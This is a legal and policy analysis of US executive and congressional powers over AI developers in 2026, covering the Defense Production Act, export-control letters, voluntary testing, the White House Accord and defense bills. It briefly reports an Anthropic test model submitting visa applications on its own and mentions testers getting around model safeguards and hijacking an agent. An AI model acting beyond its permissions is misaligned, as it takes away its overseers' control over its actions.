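The FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones are a partial precedent. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general statute that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused to issue the order, reasoning that Congress had chosen not to grant the power the government wanted. The Defense Production Act is explicitly about compelling companies, so the government would start from a stronger position against Anthropic. But forced retraining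 would raise the First Amendment claim that purchasing conditions mostly avoid, because the company could no longer refuse the work.

Such an order could also defeat its own purpose. The Pentagon later claimed that it could not trust Anthropic to supply an honest model. It would have considerably more reason to distrust a model retrained under threat of prosecution by engineers who objected to the work.

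Because the Act carries criminal penalties, a company that received an order would probably comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. Hegseth may not have needed to win that case, since, as Baker observed, "the availability of potential authority" can be enough to get a result through consultation. Anthropic still refused, and on February 27 the administration apparently dropped the idea of using the Act in favor of the supply chain designation, as Hickok recounts.

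The threat later hurt the government in court. Judge Lin noted that the government had threatened to use the Act, which would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, days before Hegseth designated the company a danger. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because a military can depend on a supplier it distrusts, but it would not normally respond to that distrust by demanding more of the supplier's product.

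The threat also drew criticism from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, who warned that using the Act against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026). That support matters because Congress must keep renewing the Act. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act for five years but limit the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could restrict the executive's use of Title I. The restriction may be modest, since the President declares national emergencies.

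### How export controls reach an AI company

Export controls normally begin with a list of goods, software and technology that companies may need a license to send abroad, depending on the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The Commerce Department draws up the list under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. A company can look up whether its product is on the list, and the same entry applies to its competitors.

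Export controls can apply to technology shared within the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen, the regulations can treat this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export." AI companies employ many foreign nationals, so a control on their technology can affect their own employees as well as their customers.

BIS can also inform a single company by letter that it needs a license for particular transactions, even if its product is not otherwise restricted. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule. A letter lets Commerce stop a dangerous shipment without waiting months for a rule, but the government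 does not publish these letters, so competitors and the public may never learn what standard Commerce applied.

Courts have little power to review these decisions. ECRA exempts Commerce's actions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the parts that let judges set aside arbitrary decisions. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged a trade restriction, and the D.C. Circuit held that the exemption barred its Administrative Procedure Act claims. The company could still argue that Commerce had exceeded its authority, but it had to show that officials had violated a clear and mandatory limit. Constitutional claims also remain possible. Judge Lin found the section 3252 designation arbitrary, but a court could not have ruled against an export control letter on that ground.

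### June 12 to 30, 2026

Anthropic released two models on June 9, 2026, according to Harris and Cho. It limited Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organizations because the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the public.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a license before any export or transfer of either model to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic announced that it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Because the company could not quickly tell which customers were American,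 the license requirement led to Americans losing access to Fable 5 without Commerce having to order it.

The letter's stated reason was that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, attributes this to Reuters, which obtained a copy. According to press accounts, the letter was sent because an American company had told senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown flaws and write working attack code. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models.

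On June 26, Lutnick loosened the controls with a second letter, which removed the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, Anthropic had promised to cooperate with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for both models. Lutnick also determined that appropriate safeguards were in place against diversion, in which the models reach people who should not have them.

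A third letter, dated June 30, ended the controls on both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick as telling Anthropic that a license was "no longer required." The company said the same day that it would begin restoring access on July 1, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced.

Some parts of this account are better documented than others. Anthropic's announcements confirm the shutdown and the return of the models, and the press has quoted the June 26 and June 30 letters. Commerce had not published the June 12 letter when lawyers first analyzed it, but Reuters' copy and Mayer Brown's detailed account of its legal grounds leave little doubt that it existed. Harris and Cho, writing for Congress, still say that Commerce "reportedly" imposed the controls. Press reports are the only evidence for the tip from another company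 and for its connection to Lutnick's decision.

There is also no good public evidence about how serious the weakness was. An urgent suspension was reasonable if the weakness gave ordinary users reliable access to Mythos-level hacking skills, but singling out one developer is harder to justify if other companies' models had the same flaw, as Anthropic claimed. On June 26 another developer said that it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request, so officials were apparently worried about more than one company. That weakens the speculation that the administration was targeting Anthropic because of its earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

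### Was the June 12 letter lawful?

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, the ECRA section on emerging technologies essential to national security, allows interim controls. The other, in the regulations, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

The best case for the letter starts with the models' capabilities, since a model that can find unknown software flaws and write attack code would plainly interest a foreign intelligence service. Congress also expected Commerce to act before finishing a rule, since the section on emerging technologies mentions letters to individual companies as a form of interim control. Listing the models publicly first would have given hostile users time to exploit them.

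The legal theory was nevertheless new. Mayer Brown writes that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. Commerce might answer that the models help people produce hacking tools, some of which it already controls. But the definition requires the information to be necessary, and skilled people write such tools without Claude.

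Remote access is an even bigger problem for the government because Fable 5 users receive answers but never a copy of the model. BIS had advised in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS may not already have it. However, courts usually give unpassed bills little weight, and an agency can change its advice. Commerce would have a stronger case if it limited its claim to dangerous outputs, such as working attack code sent to a user abroad.

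The letter's worldwide scope is also hard to reconcile with its stated reason. The military intelligence rule covers particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter blocked users in Canada as well as Russia. The government could respond that a spy can easily pose as a Canadian online, but that is a better reason to check users carefully than to ban them all. The section on emerging technologies has no country limit, but it covers technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process with public comment. A challenger could ask whether Commerce had put either model through that process.

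An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. Its argument about remote access looks strong, but the customer would probably have to show a clear violation, not just a better reading of the law. The case may also be moot because the controls have ended. If so, Commerce could use the same theory again without any judge having approved it.

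### Speed, reach and safeguards

| Power | Speed | Reach | Safeguards for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing condition | Months for a new clause; GSA's took about seven from first draft to effect | Companies that sign, and their subcontractors | It can comment, protest the terms or decline to sell |
| Rated order under Title I | Quick for existing products | Any company the President finds capable of the work | It can reject some orders unless Commerce directs otherwise, and can sue |
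| Information demand under section 705 | Weeks or months to write the questions and collect answers | Companies the President selects, including those that sell nothing to the government | It can challenge the demand, but does not have to change its product |
| Export control letter | Immediate | Foreign users and employees, and in practice American users as well | It can apply for a license or negotiate; court review is very narrow |

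The export letter was the fastest of these and reached the most people, but it had the fewest safeguards. Even the FASCSA designation, which Hegseth made without advance notice, came with a right to seek review in the D.C. Circuit. The quick reversal in June came more from negotiation than from any legal protection. A company that had less money or was less useful to the government might have waited much longer for a reversal.

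An export letter is also a poor substitute for a safety rule, because it cannot require a developer to test a model and does not protect against an American criminal who uses the same attack code. Still, a government that can block a product has considerable leverage over how the company releases the next one. Anthropic's commitment on "protocols and standards and releases" accompanied the partial lifting of the controls, though no statute required it. Safety conditions obtained this way may be sensible, but other developers cannot see exactly what they are or count on the same treatment.

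In EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Export law is at least statutory. It would meet more of that description if it had a public standard that applied to every developer and a deadline for Commerce to explain its decision. Mayer Brown suggests a step in that direction: BIS could publish the technical features that concern it in a temporary category on the control list.

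Companies are adapting to the letters. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider controls that check users' nationality. A developer with such checks could obey the next letter by cutting off only foreign nationals. That would spare American customers, but it would also make the letters politically easier for the government to send, because fewer voters would notice.

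## Voluntary testing and safety agreements with the White House

Congress has not given the President a general power to make AI developers test their models or hire auditors. The Trump administration has instead asked developers to agree to such measures, through CAISI's testing agreements, an executive order in June 2026 and an accord that six companies signed in September.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

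CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up in November 2023 after President Biden's executive order on AI. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), develops measurements and technical standards but is not a regulator. In August 2024 the institute announced its first developer agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company agreed to give the institute access to its major new models before and after release, and the institute offered to suggest safety improvements.

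The institute continued after Biden's order was revoked. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed it CAISI and narrowed its focus to risks that testers can demonstrate, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI also looks for security flaws and hidden functions in foreign models.

In a typical evaluation, testers measure how well a model performs potentially harmful tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, and try to get around its safeguards. CAISI can share its findings with the developer, but it cannot set a passing score, delay a release or require developers to submit models.

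CAISI also cannot publish freely. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority, so what CAISI can say about an unreleased model depends largely on the developer's consent. It has more freedom with models that anyone can download, and in September 2025 it published a detailed and unflattering evaluation of DeepSeek's models.

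### The executive order of June 2, 2026

By the spring of 2026, officials were most worried about models that find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to a small group of partners, including banks and large technology companies (Fortune, 2026). Trump was due to sign an order on such models in May, but the White House withdrew it after technology executives had already arrived for the ceremony (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order*, 2026). That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version Trump signed on June 2, Executive Order 14409, allows 30 days.

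In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump assigned the testing program to the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They had 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking skills and a voluntary framework for developers. The text names no statute as its authority for the program, and it hardly needs one because it gives duties only to agencies.

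Under the order, the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model," a term the order leaves undefined, as the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) noted. The decision depends only on "advanced cyber capabilities," so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. Commerce and NIST only advise, and the order does not mention CAISI.

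A published test would be easy to train for and might teach attackers something, so there are good reasons to keep it secret, but secrecy also prevents a developer from checking that its competitors face the same threshold. The NSA's job includes breaking into foreign networks, so it has its own interest in a model that finds unknown flaws. The order calls for protections on confidentiality, intellectual property and "use." A developer should want those terms to state whether the NSA may use the model for its own operations while testing it.

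Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners." Some accounts describe this as 30 days before public release, which may come later. If a company planned to give a model to selected banks on October 1 and to everyone on November 1, the government's access would begin in early September at the earliest. Thirty days is a maximum, so three days of access would also fit the wording. The wording fits poorly when a developer releases a model directly to the public without first giving it to partners.

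Participating developers can help choose the trusted partners and may see the government's assessments of their models. The partners get time to repair their systems before attackers can use the same model. Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Developers do not get a certificate of approval or protection from later enforcement.

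The developer also does not have to fix what the testers find. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Ten days later, Commerce required an export license for two of Anthropic's models. The two actions are legally compatible, because section 3(c) limits only the testing program and Commerce relied on a separate statute. But the license requirement gave developers reason to doubt how voluntary the new arrangement would be.

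### From the June memorandum to a working framework

Later in June, Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI, which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). According to *The White House In Audio*, a podcast that summarizes official documents, the memorandum directs the government to adopt models from several vendors at once and to create a reserve of outside experts. It also forbids companies from disabling, modifying or degrading an AI system that American forces depend on unless the government approves first.

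The last provision addresses Under Secretary Michael's claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. The rule would bind companies only if the Pentagon put it into its contracts. A developer that runs its own safety software on the military's system, as OpenAI does, might then need permission to block a newly discovered way around the safeguards. A sensible clause would approve urgent security fixes in advance.

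Officials finished the voluntary framework close to the deadline. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the White House reviewed it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on August 3 and 4. According to Mondaq, the administration had by then also launched GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse that the June order directed the Treasury to form. Government and industry use it to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

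Those steps show that a testing process exists, but because the benchmark is classified and the framework protects developers' confidential information, outsiders cannot easily tell how many models companies have submitted, how long the government had them or whether anyone changed a model as a result.

### The White House Accord

The June framework addresses one risk at one point in a model's lifecycle. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document signed on September 29, covers more risks and continues to apply after a model's release. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed it. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models and supply the Pentagon's classified networks, did not.

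Each company promised four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the wording. The original text had no deadlines, but officials and the companies agreed on some at a December 3 meeting, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | What each company promised | Dates from the December meeting |
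|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, and keep them from hacking | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
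| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

This structure resembles the way large companies check their financial accounts. An auditor who works inside a company for months can see whether staff ignore alarms or skip steps, which a 30-day test of a finished model would probably miss. The audit also covers training, when a model may already be able to do damage.

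The Accord's main weakness is that each company decides what passes. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it provides no common auditor or single testing method. Each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays for it. None of the four layers requires the company to publish the results or sets a level of danger at which it must stop training or withhold a model. A company could find a serious problem, report it to the board committee, release the model after a modest repair, and still comply fully.

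Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump has called it "morally binding." The signatories accepted that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense, but did not ask for that now. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

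The companies also promised to meet regularly to set common standards, which could expose them to antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing developers of coordinating to slow AI development. An invitation from the President does not exempt companies from antitrust law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a defense to companies that join a formal voluntary agreement, but this requires the Attorney General's involvement and public notice. Nothing reported about the Accord suggests that the White House used that procedure. Companies may therefore find it safer to share testing methods than to agree on when to delay a model.

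### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and the other leaders are Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Trump said the group would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers, and AI companies.

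The Force has to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, says this period began on October 15, when the Force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter. The report would then be due around February 12, 2027.

At that meeting, the leaders commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. David Sacks will lead the study, which will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability." The Force also divided its work among three committees, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael runs the committee on incident reporting, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross,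 lead a separate group on carrying out the Accord.

NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports, citing a White House account, that the task force discussed no new laws or rules. Clayton may let the industry create a self-regulatory organization, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees stock exchanges that police their own members. The exchanges differ from such an AI organization because securities law gives them the power and the duty to enforce their rules, while an AI company could leave its industry body if it disliked a decision.

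**Reporting incidents.** Michael's committee is to create a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The same week, the Force's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated." They named no penalty, and nobody has set a reporting deadline, so it is hard to say when a report is late.

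Companies also have a reason not to report problems with their models. Michael wrote the memo that labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and under the D.C. Circuit's broad definition of that risk, a candid report about a model's odd behavior could help justify excluding its developer. Aviation partly solves this problem by letting pilots report mistakes to a system run by NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not use those reports to punish them. A similar rule for AI incidents, with an exception for companies that acted recklessly, would probably produce more reports than a warning does.

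The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5 to work with Clayton. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the unit will pursue foreign governments, criminal organizations and fraudsters who compromise or misuse American AI. This work is mostly separate from checking whether a developer has kept its promises.

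### What could make the promises stick

Writing a promise into a federal contract is the most direct way to make it enforceable. An agency could do this with the Accord's controls, though the Procurement Act would more easily support requiring an audit of the model the agency is buying than requiring board oversight of all the company's models. The Accord is not tied to federal contracts, and a signatory can break it without breaching any contract.

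Early access is a weaker incentive. The June framework gives developers a say in choosing trusted partners, but Anthropic had already chosen partners for Mythos without it. Developers probably value a good relationship with officials who buy models and can restrict exports more. Reputation also matters, especially now that the commitments have dates. Nobody could say when a company had failed to be "robust," but customers, employees and journalists can ask on January 1 whether each company has hired its auditor.

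The threat of export controls is much more powerful. Mondaq suggests that participation in the June framework may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and reputational damage. The June export control letter to Anthropic is a concrete example of that risk.

The threat may persuade a reluctant company to test its models properly. But officials can use the same threat to press any demand, including ones unrelated to safety. It also depends on their willingness to carry it out, and an administration eager to see American models sold abroad may not block another one over a missed audit.

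**Deceptive claims.** The FTC can enforce some promises that companies make voluntarily. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The commission must show that a claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that it is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. A first violation usually leads to an order rather than a fine, but violating the order can lead to a large fine. Facebook settled charges in 2012 that it had misled users about privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement.

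A case would be strong if a developer advertised that an independent auditor had confirmed its safety controls when the auditor had found that they did not work. A claim that the controls are "robust" would make a weak case, because people can reasonably disagree about what the word means. A private assurance to Clayton would not mislead consumers, but knowingly giving a federal agency materially false information can be a separate crime, even in a voluntary report.

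Another limit is that the FTC can punish a company for misdescribing what it does, but generally cannot make it keep a promise forever. A developer can announce that it is leaving the Accord, correct its marketing and stop following its commitments. Strict enforcement might even encourage companies to promise less or use vaguer words.

On September 30, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI developers across the industry, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported that the investigation had been under way for weeks, so it began before the companies signed the Accord. An investigation lets the FTC demand internal documents and sworn answers, which neither CAISI nor the Accord's auditors can do, but it is not a finding that anyone broke the law. Clayton has said that the FTC or the Justice Department would handle any wrongdoing by AI companies. That puts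 Ferguson in an awkward position, because he heads the FTC and also helps lead the group that works with the developers on their commitments.

### Tests, changes and stopped releases

It is too early to judge compliance with the Accord, because the first deadlines fall at the end of December 2026. The best available comparison is the set of voluntary commitments that Biden obtained from AI companies, starting in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept the commitments. The average score was 53 percent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83 percent. For protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17 percent. Some companies may protect their weights well without describing how, so the low score may partly reflect secrecy, but outsiders have little reason to be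 reassured by a promise they cannot check.

Testing makes a model safer only if someone responds by changing the model, restricting its release or deciding not to release it. Even perfect compliance with a promise to test would not show that this happened. The known cases differ a good deal in what followed the tests.

| Case | What the government did | What happened to the product | Could the company refuse? |
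|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | The US and British AI safety institutes tested it before release | Anthropic released it | Yes |
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI found two security flaws | OpenAI fixed them | Yes |
| Another developer's new models, June 2026 | Officials asked for a limited first release | The developer began with a small group of partners | Yes, at some risk |
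| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Commerce required an export license | Anthropic disabled both until Commerce loosened the controls | No |

In the 2024 test, publicly known jailbreaks defeated the model's built-in safeguards in most attempts. Anthropic released the model in October, and the institutes published their results in November. The findings may have helped the company improve later safeguards, but there is no public sign that they delayed the model's release.

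The 2025 case shows that voluntary testing works well for finding and fixing security flaws. ChatGPT Agent operates a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. By combining the two flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent, CAISI's testers could take over its session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. It had good reason to cooperate, since the flaws were easy to fix and threatened its own customers. A voluntary agreement would be much harder to sustain if testers found a model too dangerous to sell.

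The third case is better evidence that companies will accept a real restriction, because limiting a release to selected partners burdens a developer more than a quick repair does. But the developer announced that restriction while Fable 5 was still under export controls, so it may have felt it had little choice.

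## What Congress has legislated and where it has left room

Developers' safety commitments to the White House are voluntary because no statute requires them. Congress has passed laws on how federal agencies use AI, what they must report about it, and which Chinese products the Pentagon must avoid. It has not decided whether a developer may limit what the military does with its model, or whether anyone must test a frontier model before release. Bills on autonomous weapons and frontier models were pending in early December 2026, when the outgoing Congress had about a month left. Democrats won both chambers on November 3 and take control on January 3, 2027.

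### Congress's tools and the President's veto

Most of Congress's tools work through legislation, which the President can veto. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber but rarely does. It overrode only one veto in Trump's first term, on the NDAA for fiscal 2021, which he rejected partly because it left in place a law that shields internet companies from lawsuits over their users' posts.

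| Tool | AI example | Can a veto block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The AI in Government Act of 2020 makes OMB write AI guidance for agencies | Yes |
| Ban | The fiscal 2026 NDAA makes the Pentagon remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems | Yes |
| Spending condition | The current stopgap funding law stops the Pentagon from starting new programs, including AI programs | Yes, though Congress can also refuse to provide the money |
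| Required notice | The Pentagon must tell Congress when it changes its directive on autonomous weapons | Yes, when Congress creates the duty |
| Expiry date | The Defense Production Act's main powers end on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews them | No, because the powers lapse if Congress does nothing |
| Review of an agency rule | Congress could try to overturn GSA's AI clause once the formal rulemaking ends | Yes |
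| Hearings and subpoenas | House and Senate panels called Nvidia's chief executive to testify in December, amid criticism of chip sales to China | No |

The veto protects existing law, so it helps a President keep broad powers he already has, such as the exclusion powers in FASCSA. When a power has an expiry date, Congress has the advantage, because the President needs both chambers to pass an extension and either one can demand changes in return. FASCSA's exclusion powers also expire, but not until the end of 2033.

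Congress can similarly refuse money, since Trump cannot veto a bill that it never passes. The administration's request for AI infrastructure depends on its $350 billion reconciliation package. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House's budget resolution allowed only $60 billion for defense, and the Senate had not adopted a resolution. By early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* carried a headline saying that reconciliation appeared to have hit a dead end.

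Congress can also hold back smaller sums to get an official's attention. The Senate's draft defense bill, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would withhold some funds until the Pentagon has reported on its process for buying software and revised it. Two other sections would limit travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering, a post held by Emil Michael. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate bill contains many such travel restrictions, which last until officials meet set objectives.

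Requirements to notify Congress are weaker because they do not let it block an executive decision. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot give itself the power to cancel such decisions except by passing a law. An official can also send a notice that says very little, as Hegseth did in his letters about the section 3252 designation, although a court may later hold that against the government, as Judge Lin did.

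The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress overturn a recent agency rule with a resolution that needs only simple majorities and that a Senate minority cannot filibuster. But a President is unlikely to sign a resolution against his own administration's rule, so the act works best soon after a change of President, when the new one is glad to sign. The act does not cover executive orders, because the President is not an agency. It also does not cover rules of "particular applicability," which probably include an export control letter to a single company.

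### What the 2020 and 2022 acts require

Congress passed the AI in Government Act in December 2020 as part of a large spending law. The act required OMB to issue a memorandum on how agencies buy and use AI, covering ways to remove barriers to its use, protect civil liberties and reduce discriminatory results. OMB must update the memorandum every two years for ten years, and each agency must publish a plan for following it.

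The first memorandum was due in September 2021, but OMB did not issue one that met the requirement until March 2024. Congress had set no penalty for delay, and few people outside the government could easily sue over it. Such a mandate therefore depends heavily on whether the administration wants to comply and whether a congressional committee keeps asking about it.

The Advancing American AI Act, part of the fiscal 2023 NDAA, deals more directly with contracts. It requires OMB to develop a way to ensure that AI contracts protect privacy and civil rights, settle who owns and secures the data, and guard against tampering with the system. It also requires agencies to keep public inventories of how they use AI. The inventory requirement expires after five years, in early 2028, unless Congress extends it.

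OMB's memoranda combine these statutory duties with the President's own policies, and the difference matters when a new President takes office.

| Requirement on agencies | Where it comes from | Could a new President drop it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| OMB guidance on buying and using AI | The 2020 act | No, though he could change most of its contents |
| Contract protections for privacy, civil rights and data | The 2022 act | No, though OMB chooses how to provide them |
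| Public inventories of AI uses | The 2022 act | No, until the duty expires |
| A chief AI officer at each agency | Presidential policy, since neither act creates the post | Yes |
| Extra checks for high-impact AI | OMB's choice of how to meet broad statutory goals | He could replace them with different checks |
| Terms on truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | Executive Order 14319 | Yes, for new contracts |

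The neutrality terms have the weakest statutory support. Neither act mentions ideology, and the 2020 act's provisions on bias deal with discrimination under civil rights law. OMB can still defend the terms as purchasing policy under the Procurement Act. But a future OMB director could cancel them without replacing them, which the director could not do with the guidance that Congress required.

Both acts also regulate agencies rather than developers. An agency that follows every instruction in them could still buy a model that nobody has tested for dangerous capabilities.

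### The fiscal 2026 defense act

Congress wrote more specific rules for the Pentagon in the NDAA for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. The act required the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek and certain other companies with links to China, and barred contractors from using those products in their work for the department. Civilian agencies had no equivalent government-wide exclusion of DeepSeek until the FASCSA orders of October 2026.

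The act also requires the Pentagon to write a department-wide policy on AI security and a set of security requirements for companies that supply AI. The requirements must cover risks such as theft and tampering, and the Pentagon must include them in its contracts. They are the closest Congress has come to a safety standard for frontier developers, but they only protect a model from outsiders and do not address what the model might do on its own or help a user do.

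By June 2027, a new Pentagon team must develop a standard way to assess AI models. A separate steering committee must study much more advanced AI, including systems that might match human abilities across most tasks, and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. Their work could eventually lead to limits, but so far Congress has asked only for analysis.

The act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives the requirements of Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons. Earlier defense acts already required notice of changes to the directive and reports on the lethal autonomous systems that the Pentagon approves and fields. The Pentagon can still change the rules, but it must notify Congress.

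The act contains no rule on developers' usage policies because Congress finished it weeks before Hegseth ordered that AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. The fiscal 2027 bill was lawmakers' first chance to respond to the dispute with Anthropic.

### The House and Senate bills for fiscal 2027

The House passed its defense bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Greenberg Traurig and Williams, 2026), though MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives the vote as 219 to 206. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own version in June by 18 votes to 9. The full Senate never debated that version because a July 14 vote to begin debate received only 50 of the 60 votes needed, with 46 against (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). Democratic leader Chuck Schumer objected to military action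 involving Iran and to the bill's cost.

A 2026 Senate bill defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." The Senate committee wants to put much of the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, into law.

Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the proposal would require military personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment," a phrase from the directive that has never been clearly defined. The committee tries to define it through technical requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and switch to manual control if something fails. The system would have to give them enough data to monitor it, and would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets.

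The last requirement would be the hardest to meet for a weapon that relies on a language model. Engineers can log the model's inputs and outputs, but its written explanation of a choice may not match the process that produced the choice. The Pentagon would have to decide whether such a log counts as a record of "logic." If it does not, the rule might keep language models out of target selection.

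The committee would also write the directive's review process into law and set standards for testing. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to check that these systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, so Congress would probably need to restore the money for the office to do this well.

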